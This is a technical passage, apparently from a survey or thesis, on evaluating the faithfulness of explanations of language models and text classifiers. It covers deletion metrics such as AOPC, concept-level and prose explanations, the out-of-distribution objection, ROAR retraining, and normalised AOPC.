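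One test in the thesis does keep the links, by giving both halves of a pair the same number. It trains a second network to predict the first network's labels from texts in which the explanation is marked, which is forward prediction with a machine in place of a person. Span pairs helped the second network most in nine of the 12 comparisons, but the result depends on how the explanation is presented. BERT models generally gained more when the explanation came after the text, and BART models when it was marked within the text. More importantly, an explanation can help a second network predict the label even if the first network did not rely on it.

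### Concepts inside the network

Concept-based explanations describe patterns in a model's hidden layers instead of words in a text. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as a function $a(h)$, where $h$ is the list of numbers that a hidden layer computes for a token. The concept is active when $a(h)$ is positive. One of the concepts examined in the paper responds to "north", "west", "South" and "eastern", but also to "dorsal".

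A researcher cannot remove this concept by deleting words, because no word expresses only this concept. Deleting "north" from "They sailed north along the coast" also removes everything else the word contributes to the sentence, while "sailed" and "coast" may keep the concept active. The resulting fall in the model's score would measure the importance of the word "north", not of the concept.

Li and colleagues therefore remove the concept from the hidden layer. They look for the list of numbers $h'$ that is closest to $h$ but leaves the concept inactive:

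$$\min_{h'} \|h' - h\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a(h') = 0$$

Many concepts are simply directions in the hidden layer, with $a(h) = v^\top h$ for some fixed list of numbers $v$. The solution is then

$$h' = h - \frac{v^\top h}{v^\top v}\,v$$

For instance, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 1)$, then $v^\top h = 7$ and $v^\top v = 2$. Subtracting $7/2 = 3.5$ from both entries of $h$ gives $h' = (-0.5, 0.5)$, on which the concept scores zero. The rest of the network runs on $h'$ instead of $h$, and the researcher measures how much the output changes. Li and colleagues measure this in several ways, including the change in one output's score and the distance between the whole probability distributions before and after.

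This applies comprehensiveness to the hidden layer, since it removes what the explanation identifies and measures the damage. It differs from AOPC because a single concept has no deletion order, and because Li and colleagues average the effect over a large sample of text, so the result describes the model in general and not one prediction. A researcher with a ranked list of concepts could remove them one after another and draw a curve, but the area under it would not be comparable with the area from deleting words.

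Li and colleagues also tested the measures themselves on 100 individual neurons and 100 concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden layers down into a large set of directions. The faithfulness measures gave consistent results on different subsets of the data, except for one that compared the model's training loss before and after a tiny increase in the concept. But the correlation between different faithfulness measures was only about 0.5 on average, so a concept could look important by one measure and unimportant by another. The main experiments used one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and the measures may behave differently in larger ones.

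### Explanations in prose

A language model can also explain its answer in ordinary sentences. Asked which country the director of the film *Persona* came from, it may answer "Sweden" and add that Ingmar Bergman, a Swede, directed the film. The explanation depends on Bergman, but his name isn't in the question, so it can't be deleted. Deleting "Persona" would probably change the answer, but this would only show that the answer depends on which film the question names, not whether the model identified Bergman as a step towards its answer.

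Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, look for Bergman inside the network instead. The test has three steps:

1. A second language model reads the explanation and extracts the concepts it mentions, in this case "Ingmar Bergman".
2. The researchers test whether each concept plays a part in the layers and token positions that matter for the answer.
3. The faithfulness score is the share of the extracted concepts that pass.

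For two-step questions like the one about *Persona*, the second step uses a tool called Patchscopes to translate hidden layers into words. The explanation passes if the name it gives appears in at least one of these translations. For Gemma-2-27B, the largest model tested, explanations passed for 68.8% of correct answers and 60.2% of wrong ones. For Gemma-2-2B, the smallest, they passed more often for wrong answers (57.6%) than for correct ones (48.4%).

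Neither a pass nor a failure is conclusive, because a hidden layer may contain Bergman's name without the later layers using it, and the translation may miss a name that is there. Bhan and colleagues found the right intermediate name in the hidden layers for only 48% to 65% of correct answers, depending on the model. They suggest that the models sometimes take a shortcut, such as associating *Persona* directly with Sweden. An explanation that cites Bergman would then be true but unfaithful.

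The version for classifiers comes closer to a deletion test. It builds a direction for each concept by averaging the hidden layers for texts that contain the concept and subtracting the average for texts that don't. It then fits a straight line to the label's probability as it erases more and more of that direction. The slope is the concept's importance, and a slope that is not statistically significant counts as zero. On correctly classified news articles, explanations by Gemma-2-9B scored 96.0% and those by the larger Gemma-2-27B scored 74.0%.

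This version works only for concepts that are on a list prepared in advance and that a simple linear test can detect in the network. The score also does not measure what an explanation leaves out. If a model relied mainly on a reporter's name and slightly on the word "shares", an explanation that mentioned only "shares" could still score 100%.

Other tests do not alter the hidden layers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a counterfactual test in which a researcher inserts a word into the input. If the answer changes, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention that word. The basic test requires no probabilities, and researchers have adapted it to closed models that do not return them. Bhan and colleagues object that the model may base its new answer on some other part of the altered text, so an explanation that omits the inserted word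 is not necessarily unfaithful. Another test computes word scores for the answer and for the explanation, then checks whether the same words matter for both. Agreement is some evidence of faithfulness, but the answer and the explanation can depend on the same words for different reasons.

These tests don't appear to measure the same quality. In one experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, three language models wrote several chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning before an answer, for each question. The researchers used one test to pick out the most and least faithful chains, trained the model to prefer the most faithful ones, and then applied six tests to the results. Among the tests that alter the input or the written reasoning, training on one usually did not improve the scores on the others. A faithfulness score for a written explanation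 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

### Models that return no probabilities

AOPC requires label probabilities but no access to a model's weights. What a researcher can compute for a commercial model therefore depends on what its interface returns:

| Access to the model | Explanation methods that work | Deletion measures that work |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All | All |
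| Probability of any label | Word omission, LIME, SHAP | AOPC, comprehensiveness, sufficiency, log-odds, switching point |
| Probabilities of the likeliest tokens only | The same, with gaps | AOPC while the original label stays on the list |
| Text only | The same, based on label changes or repeated answers | Switching point |

In the third row's case, deleting the few words that a good explanation ranks highest should make the original label unlikely, but an unlikely label may drop off the interface's list. The researcher then knows only that its probability is below the lowest one shown. Treating that probability as zero makes the best explanations look slightly better than they are.

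When the interface returns only text, researchers cannot compute AOPC directly, and the switching point is the obvious substitute. They can also estimate the probability by asking the same question many times, provided that the interface samples answers according to the model's probabilities. If the true probability is 0.5, an estimate from 100 answers has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100} = 0.05$, and a drop between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.07. This is precise enough to detect a fall from 0.95 to 0.50, but not to separate two explanation methods whose AOPCs differ by 0.01. Repeating each question also multiplies the number of model calls by 100.

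### Generated answers

A model that writes free text computes a new probability distribution over its whole vocabulary for each token, rather than probabilities for a single label. An answer of 20 tokens therefore involves 20 predictions, and each may depend on different parts of the prompt.

*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) explains each of these predictions separately. It starts by giving the tokens so far random importance scores. It then replaces a random 30% of the tokens with plausible alternatives from another language model and checks how far the probability of the next token falls. If it falls a lot, the replaced tokens gain importance and the others lose it. ReAGent repeats this until it can replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and still find the original next token among the model's top three predictions. It needs the model's probabilities but not its weights or gradients.

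The evaluation of the scores starts from "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which randomly set some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero instead of deleting whole tokens. For comprehensiveness, a token with an importance of 0.9 loses about 90% of its numbers, and one with an importance of 0.1 loses about 10%. This removes the need to choose how many top words to delete, but the result now depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so the test is not equivalent to AOPC.

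The soft measures were also designed for classifiers. Zhao and Shan could not treat the next token as the label, because the vocabulary is so large that the probability of any one token was too sensitive to small changes in the input. Using measures adapted to text generation, they report that ReAGent was consistently more faithful than seven standard attribution methods on three tasks and six models, which had between about 350 million and 6.7 billion weights. ReAGent works by disturbing the input and measuring the effect on the output, so measures of the same kind may favour it, much as AOPC may favour word omission.

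A researcher who wants one score for a whole answer can hold the answer fixed and compute its log-probability. For an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and a prompt $x$, this is

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9, so the whole answer has probability 0.72. After the researcher masks one word of the prompt, the token probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, and the answer's probability is 0.09. The log-probability has fallen by $\log(0.72/0.09) = 2.08$. Averaging such falls over several deletion steps gives an AOPC for the whole answer.

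However, an AOPC based on an answer's log-probability tracks only one exact wording. In one of Zhao and Shan's datasets, a story describes Joe ripping his backpack and buying another, and the question is why he needed a new one. "Because his old one was ripped" and "His backpack had torn" are the same answer. If masking a word in the story only makes the model switch from the first wording to the second, the log-probability of the first falls even though the model's answer still means the same thing.

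Users of a model that answers from documents often want to know whether an answer came from a document or from the model's training, and even a real fall in log-probability may not show this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* tests whether explanations reveal the source by using documents that contradict what the model learned in training. If the model would answer "Havana" from memory and the document gives "Accra", then the answer "Accra" must have come from the document, and a good explanation should rank that word highest. Gradient-based explanations were of little use for this, and according to the thesis, word explanations can score highly on faithfulness and still be poor guides to where an answer came from. The test has a known right answer, which is rare, but it works only for questions constructed in this way.

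### The number of model calls

Computing AOPC with Nguyen's ten deletions takes 11 runs of the model per text, including one on the intact text. Comparing eight explanation methods on 1,000 texts takes 81,000 runs, because the methods can share only the run on the intact text. That many runs is trivial for a small classifier on the researcher's own computer but may be expensive for a large model behind a paid interface.

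Long inputs require even more computation. The medical articles in DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark average 4,761 tokens. For an article of that length, measuring at five deletion levels takes six runs, but masking one token at a time until none remain, as Edin and colleagues do, takes 4,762. Since masking does not shorten the text, the model would have to process more than 22 million tokens to evaluate one explanation. Using a few fixed levels takes far less computation, but it ignores how the explanation ranks words within each level.

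Computing the explanation often takes more computation than evaluating it. *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* uses 500 samples for each directed interaction and four model outputs for each sample. A 50-word review has 2,450 directed interactions, so explaining it takes 4.9 million outputs if none can be reused. For generated text, ReAGent repeats its whole procedure for every token of the answer.

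Researchers usually respond by testing fewer and shorter texts. *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* used only 100 Yelp reviews of businesses, each with at most 100 words, although the average review in the test set has 136. With BERT as the classifier, Archipelago had an AOPC of 0.0461 and HEDGE had 0.0459. With so few texts, that difference is too small to favor either method, and the results are weak evidence about longer reviews.

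## When deleting words produces text the model was never trained on

AOPC presupposes that a classifier still behaves meaningfully after a researcher has cut words out of its input. The main objection to this has four steps:

1. Deleting words produces unnatural text, such as "The is".
2. The classifier's developers neither trained nor tested it on text of that kind.
3. Its score may therefore fall because the text is odd.
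4. So a fall in the score does not show that the deleted words mattered.

Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution because they are unlike the model's training and test data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) made the argument for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, and the researchers who developed Integrated Directional Gradients later used it against deletion metrics for text.

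How unnatural the text is, whether the training data included anything like it, and how much this lowers the score are empirical questions whose answers differ between models and between ways of removing words. Whether a fall in the score shows that the deleted words mattered also depends on what "mattered" means.

### How much altered text disturbs a model

Some deletions leave ordinary text. Removing "painfully" from "The plot is painfully dull" leaves "The plot is dull", but removing "dull" leaves a fragment. The text usually gets stranger with each deletion, so the objection applies more strongly to the later steps of AOPC than to the early ones.

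Replacing a word with a mask token may produce text closer to the model's training data than deleting the word, because BERT and RoBERTa were first trained to predict masked words. However, developers usually mask only 12% or 15% of the tokens in this training, while a deletion test may mask all of them. Developers then train the model further on the classification task (fine-tuning) using unmasked text, so the model may lose what it had learned about the mask token.

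Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, gave RoBERTa models texts that consisted entirely of mask tokens. The only information in such a text is its length, so a model should predict the most common label. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than they would have by always predicting that label.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing randomly chosen tokens. They deleted the tokens, replaced them with mask tokens, set their embeddings to zero, stopped the network from attending to them, or filled the gaps with words proposed by BERT and averaged the predictions. Because all five methods removed the same tokens, Hase et al. attributed differences in accuracy to the method.

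Mask tokens and switched-off attention reduced accuracy the least. On sentences from film reviews, deletion lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 percentage points more than switched-off attention did, and zero embeddings lowered BERT's by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. Filling the gaps with likely words produces the most natural text, but its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best option. This probably reflects a weakness in using accuracy to compare the methods. If BERT replaces "dull" with "funny", the sentence reads well but now contains evidence for the opposite label.

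Unfamiliar input can ruin an image model's predictions. Hooker and colleagues overwrote a random 90% of each photograph in the ImageNet collection, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on photographs like these.

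The effect on text can be far milder. When Nguyen deleted random words from film reviews, her neural network's score hardly changed, but it fell substantially when she deleted the words that word omission ranked highest. Missing words alone can't explain that difference. Random deletion is an imperfect control, though, because deleting words in the order of a good ranking removes those with the most content first and may leave stranger text behind.

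The objection that deletion produces unfamiliar text doesn't apply to logistic regression, because the remaining words contribute exactly as much as before. Neural networks combine words, so deleting one can change what the others contribute, and the size of that change has to be measured experimentally.

### What a fall in the score shows

Hase and colleagues agree that out-of-distribution text is a problem but reject Hooker and colleagues' reason. They argue that, for a particular trained model, there is no doubt that replacing the words changed the output and caused the fall. Training on such text might have changed how the model reacted, but it would also have produced a different model.

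One argument is that people expect importance scores to reflect what the model has learned from data to treat as evidence for a label. When deleting words produces unfamiliar text, the model's output also depends on accidents of training, such as the network's random starting values.

Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model trained to classify single words by sentiment. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment data, and records how far the predicted probability drops. Suppose two copies trained from different random seeds both assign "awful" a 0.98 probability of being negative, but one assigns the mask token 0.50 and the other assigns it 0.90. The importance of "awful" is then 0.48 in the first copy and 0.08 in the second, even if both learned the same thing about every word in the data. A metric that uses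 the mask token also depends on the random seed in this way.

A fall in the score proves that the words mattered only in the sense that replacing them in this way changed this model's output. It doesn't show whether the model had learned to treat the words as evidence.

A low AOPC is ambiguous too. If a model labels almost every fragment "negative", deleting the decisive words from a negative review will barely lower the model's score for "negative", so a correct explanation will get a low AOPC. On positive reviews, almost any explanation will get a high AOPC.

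AOPC still provides some evidence of faithfulness, but that evidence is ambiguous because deleting words can produce text unlike the model's training data. Comparing two explanations of the same prediction cancels out the disturbance common to both deletion orders, but not the part that depends on which words are missing. A researcher can estimate that part by deleting random words and by repeating the test with a different replacement for the deleted words.

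### How the replacement can favour some methods

Another criticism, repeated in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), is that faithfulness metrics give better scores to explanation methods that replace removed input in the same way the metrics do. Word omission is the clearest example, because it scores each word by how much the predicted probability falls when that word is deleted, which is also what the first step of AOPC measures.

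Suppose a model gives "The plot is painfully dull" a score of 0.95 for "negative" and reacts as follows when one word is missing:

| Missing word | Score after deletion | Score after masking |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| painfully | 0.88 | 0.70 |

Word omission ranks "dull" first if it deletes words and "painfully" first if it masks them. When the test also deletes words, the first drop is 0.35 for the deleting version and 0.07 for the masking version. When the test masks words, the drops are 0.20 and 0.25. Each version must have the larger first drop in the test that matches it, whatever the model relied on.

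One response is to use the same replacement for deleted words when testing every method. Edin and colleagues used the mask token, which was also their baseline for Integrated Gradients. For GPT-2, which has no mask token, they used the end-of-text token. But attention weights and plain gradients don't involve replacing words, so they have no baseline for the metric's replacement to match. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also criticizes gradients because they measure the effect of a tiny change to a word, which may not predict the effect of removing it.

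A replacement that none of the methods uses would not be neutral either, because it would test every method on a task it was not designed for. If one method beats another whether words are deleted, masked or given zero embeddings, that is probably not because the metric uses the same replacement as the winning method.

### Retraining the model after each deletion

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

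1. Train a network and compute an explanation for every training and test image.
2. Overwrite the top-ranked 10% of the pixels in every image with the average colour, then do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. At each level, train new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the procedure with random pixels for comparison.

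The new networks were trained on images with gaps, so unfamiliar gaps no longer explain a fall in accuracy. If accuracy falls faster than it does when random pixels are removed, the pixels that the explanation ranked as important are probably informative. On three collections of photographs, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than random selection. Only two methods, both of which combine the explanations of many noisy copies of an image, clearly did better.

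Hooker and colleagues used 540 altered sets of images in the experiment and trained five networks for each condition. The bigger drawback is that ROAR, as they acknowledge, no longer tests the model that produced the explanations. According to *GANMEX* (2020), AOPC measures one particular model, while ROAR is more an indicator of whether an explanation method finds the key features of the dataset.

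Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data illustrates how far apart these can be. Each example consists of 16 numbers,

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

and its label depends on whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only the first four numbers contain any information about $z$. The term $\mathbf{d}\eta$ is much stronger noise that all 16 numbers share, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ adds a little more noise.

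For the worst possible ranking, they used one that puts the other 12 numbers first. Without retraining, removing numbers in this order quickly reduced a linear model's accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held up until all 12 were gone. They concluded that the test without retraining gives a good score to a completely wrong ranking.

However, a linear model can use those 12 numbers to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the first four, so its best-fitting weights for the 12 are generally not zero. Since the trained model did rely on them, the deletion test arguably gave the correct result for the model. ROAR correctly showed where the information about the label lies.

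ROAR scores can also improve because of changes that have nothing to do with the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed heatmaps without using the model or the data. This processing can't add information about the model, but it often improved the ROAR score. They attribute the improvement to a bias toward blurry heatmaps, which has no obvious equivalent in text. Even so, a better ROAR score alone doesn't prove that an explanation is more faithful.

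### Redundant words and Recursive ROAR

Like comprehensiveness, ROAR can give a faithful explanation a low score when the text contains redundant words. If a model labels "The plot is dull and the acting is dreadful" negative because of "dull", a faithful explanation ranks that word first. ROAR masks that word and trains a new model, which can learn to use "dreadful" instead. Accuracy then stays high, just as it would if the explanation had picked an irrelevant word.

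*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by recomputing the explanation after each round of masking. Its method, Recursive ROAR, masks the top 10% of tokens in every text, retrains the model, explains the retrained model's predictions, and masks the next 10%. A faithful explanation method should now rank "dreadful" highly, so the next round removes it.

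They tested attention weights, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients on eight datasets. They used two architectures: RoBERTa and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text token by token. (Attention weights were part of the LSTM experiments only.) The score is the area between the performance curves for random masking and for the explanation, as a percentage of the area for an explanation that destroys all useful information at once. A score of zero is no better than random. These are the results for film-review sentences (SST), sentence pairs (SNLI) and artificial stories with questions (bAbI-3):

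| Dataset and network | Attention | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, LSTM | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| SST, RoBERTa | – | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| SNLI, LSTM | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | – | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3, LSTM | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |
| bAbI-3, RoBERTa | – | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

No method was consistently best. Integrated Gradients came first on SNLI with RoBERTa and last with the LSTM. The LSTM score of −27.9 is very uncertain, but its whole 95% confidence interval (about −77 to −10) is below zero. Madsen and colleagues conclude that researchers must measure faithfulness separately for each task and model. They also point out that Integrated Gradients takes about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients, which these results rarely justify.

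Recursive ROAR has the same main drawback as ROAR, since it evaluates a type of network on a dataset rather than one trained model. It also requires explaining every text in every round, which rules out slow methods such as SHAP.

Masking can also reveal the true label to the retrained model. Madsen and colleagues generate explanations for each text's true label, so an explanation may mask "bad" in negative reviews but leave it in positive ones that say "not bad". A retrained model can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Its performance stays high or even rises as more words are masked, which makes the explanation look less faithful than it is. They argue that this leak can't make an explanation look more faithful.

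### Training one model on masked text

Hase and colleagues include altered text in the original training. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. They then test explanations of this model without retraining it for each one.

The extra training lowered accuracy on intact text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. When Hase and colleagues removed random tokens, models with this training were up to 22.9 points more accurate than models without it, and the removal method then made almost no difference.

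It also changed the results of the faithfulness tests. These are sufficiency scores for BERT on SNLI, in percentage points, where lower is better:

| Explanation method | Ordinary training | Training with masked copies |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |

Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. When the model was trained in the ordinary way, the search found small sets of words on which the model was slightly more confident than on the whole text. It found none after the model was trained with masked copies. Hase and colleagues conclude that it is easier to find words that push the score to an extreme when the text is out-of-distribution, and that looking easier to explain is not a reason to prefer the ordinary model.

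The ranking of the methods also changed. Anchors, which looks for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction, scored better than LIME on the ordinary model but worse on the other one. This suggests that unfamiliar text can affect which method scores better, though the evidence isn't conclusive because the two models may rely on different words.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* extends this idea by masking a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, in half of each training batch. On 16 datasets, this did not reduce performance on intact text, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data.

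It also checks whether the masked texts are still out-of-distribution. The check records the network's hidden-layer values for masked validation texts, then calculates how unusual each test text's values are by comparison. Texts masked according to explanations consistently passed only if the training had included masking. A pass does not prove that a text is in-distribution, but most deletion tests provide less evidence than this.

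Of the nine explanation methods tested on these models, those that mask words scored highest. On film-review sentences, the area between the random curve and the explanation's curve was 51.6 for word omission, 31.8 for Integrated Gradients and 12.2 for plain gradients. The paper attributes the masking methods' higher scores to the models' new ability to handle mask tokens. But word omission also has an advantage because it replaces words in the same way as the test, and training on masked text doesn't remove that advantage. The highest score, 56.4, went to a method that searches directly for the masking order with the best test result.

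Both kinds of training require control over the model. A researcher checking a classifier already in use can only train a substitute, which has the same problem as ROAR.

### Erasing words partially

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, developed the "soft" measures that Zhao and Shan later adapted for generated text. These leave the model as it is and make the damage to the input less abrupt. If $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $a_i$ is its importance on a scale from 0 to 1, the altered embedding is

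$$\mathbf{x}'_i = \mathbf{x}_i \odot \mathbf{e}_i, \qquad \mathbf{e}_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a random list of zeros and ones, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The probability $q$ of keeping an entry is $1 - a_i$ for comprehensiveness and $a_i$ for sufficiency.

Soft comprehensiveness rated a real explanation above random scores 52.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for ordinary comprehensiveness. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% for the soft version and 34.9% for the ordinary one. The soft versions were better in 16 of 18 comparisons.

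These results are weak in absolute terms, since a coin toss would be right half the time. Ties, which don't count as successes, may explain part of this. Both comprehensiveness measures count a rise in probability as zero, so a real explanation and a random one can get the same score.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the altered text is any closer to the training data. No word has an embedding with half its entries set to zero, and fully zeroed embeddings were among the worse replacements in Hase and colleagues' experiment. Zhao and Aletras point out that their procedure resembles dropout, a training technique that randomly sets numbers inside a network to zero. Networks trained with dropout may therefore tolerate it. *Noiser* (2025) uses the sum of the two soft measures to evaluate explanations of large language models.

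### Whether large language models cope better

Large language models see far more varied text in training than a film-review classifier does, so missing words might disturb them less. The evidence is mixed. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested two versions of Gemma-2b. They had fine-tuned one to classify film-review sentences, while the other was a general model trained to follow instructions. They counted an altered sentence as out-of-distribution if the model found it less probable than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges cover three explanation methods that chose which words to alter:

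| Alteration | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Attention switched off | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Rewriting by another model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

The low figures for the fine-tuned model are only partly reassuring. By construction, about 1% of the original sentences count as out-of-distribution, so a rate of zero for masked sentences would mean they are more typical than the originals. Fine-tuning may also have changed which text the model treats as probable, in which case this check is weak evidence about the fine-tuned model.

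For the instruction-following model, special tokens were much worse than deletion, although mask tokens or switched-off attention had worked best for BERT and RoBERTa. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes that many tests replace tokens rather than delete them, partly because deletion can cause a distribution shift. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences of a prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, and its method wins all 40 comparisons on two models with eight billion weights each. If those models react to such tokens as Gemma did to mask tokens, the prompts were far from anything in their training. A simpler precaution, which Madsen and colleagues mention, is to tell the model in the prompt that some content is redacted.

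Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh propose the rewriting method in the last row of the table. They mask the 10% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, and a second language model fills the gaps with words meant to change the label. If the label doesn't change, they mask another 10%, up to half the text. The fewer tokens they have to replace to change the label, the more faithful they consider the explanation.

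On film-review sentences, one of the rewriting models had to replace 33.5% of the tokens on average to reverse the label when plain gradients chose the tokens, and 44.6% when they were chosen at random. KernelSHAP (44.1%) and Integrated Gradients (45.7%) were no better than random. Replacing words keeps the text natural, but the label then depends on the new words as well as the missing ones. Changing "dull" to "hilarious" adds evidence for "positive", so the test measures which words can reverse a decision, which is not quite the same as which words supported it.

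A large model's output may also change too little when words are deleted. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes the source sentences that an explanation selects and checks whether the model's new text still supports its original statement. The paper found that comprehensiveness is limited as a test of any explanation method because the model can write plausible text from what it learned in training. For example, a model may take a scientist's birthplace from a sentence in the prompt, then give the same birthplace after that sentence is removed. The small change would count against an explanation that correctly identified the sentence.

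## When scores can be computed but not compared

The drop in a classifier's score when words are deleted depends on the classifier as well as on the explanation. If the classifier relies entirely on one word, the score drops sharply as soon as that word is deleted, but if many words support the label, the score falls slowly whatever the order of deletion. An AOPC of 0.25 may therefore be close to the best possible result for one model and a poor result for another.

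### Limits that differ between models

Edin and colleagues illustrate this with two small linear models:

$$f_1(x) = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$f_2(x) = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

Each feature equals 1 when it is present and 0 after deletion, so both models output 1.0 for the intact input. The weights are the features' true contributions, which means that an explanation that ranks the features by weight is perfectly faithful. Deleting them in that order lowers the output as follows:

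| Features deleted | Drop for $f_1$ | Drop for $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Top one | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Top two | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Top three | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| All four | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (AOPC) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Both explanations are perfect, but the one for $f_2$ scores higher because a single feature supplies 70% of that model's output. A flawed explanation of $f_2$ can also score higher than the perfect explanation of $f_1$. For example, an explanation of $f_2$ that wrongly ranks $x_1$ second, although $x_1$ has no effect, could give the order $x_3, x_1, x_2, x_4$. The drops would then be 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, for an AOPC of 0.80.

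Deleting the features in reverse order gives the lowest possible scores, 0.50 for $f_1$ and 0.35 for $f_2$. Every explanation of $f_1$ therefore scores between 0.50 and 0.75, and every explanation of $f_2$ between 0.35 and 0.90.

The limits also depend on how a model combines its features. In another of Edin and colleagues' examples, a model outputs 0.7 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is present, plus 0.3 if $x_3$ or $x_4$ is present. Its AOPC always lies between 0.325 and 0.60. If "or" is replaced with "and", deleting either feature in a pair removes that pair's whole contribution. The range then rises to between 0.65 and 0.925, so even the worst explanation of the second model scores higher than the best explanation of the first.

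The limits of trained networks also differ. Edin and colleagues computed them for several networks on 339 very short Yelp reviews. The highest attainable AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, and the limits also varied from one review to the next. They found eleven studies in leading machine-learning venues that compared AOPC between models. Raw scores can't establish those studies' conclusions, though the conclusions may still be correct.

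### Normalised AOPC

Their remedy is to express each score as a position between the two limits for that model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}$$

For example, suppose a researcher applies the same explanation method to two models and gets these results:

| | AOPC | Lower limit | Upper limit | Normalised AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
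| Model 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80 |
| Model 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 |

Model 2 has the higher raw score, but its explanation is much further from the best score that any ordering of the words could achieve. Normalising the scores reverses the ranking of the two models.

Normalised AOPC runs from 0 for the worst possible deletion order to 1 for the best. For any linear model, random orders score 0.5 on average, so model 2's score of 0.375 would be worse than chance if the model were linear. A random order's score is therefore still worth reporting alongside a normalised one.

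Finding the exact limits means trying every order in which the words could disappear. A text of 12 words has 479,001,600 orders. (The model's output depends only on which words are missing, not on the order in which they went, so 4,096 runs of the model would be enough if the researcher stored the results. Even so, the number doubles with every extra word.)

For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which follows only the most promising orders:

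1. Delete each word on its own and keep the $B$ deletions that lower the score most.
2. Extend each of these by every remaining word, and keep the $B$ partial orders with the largest total drop so far.
3. Continue until no words are left. The best surviving order gives the upper limit.
4. Repeat the search, keeping the smallest totals, to get the lower limit.

This takes about $BN^2$ runs for a text of $N$ words. With $B = 5$ and 100 words, that is 50,000 runs, which took BERT around a minute on a data-centre graphics processor. Texts of 512 tokens took about ten minutes each.

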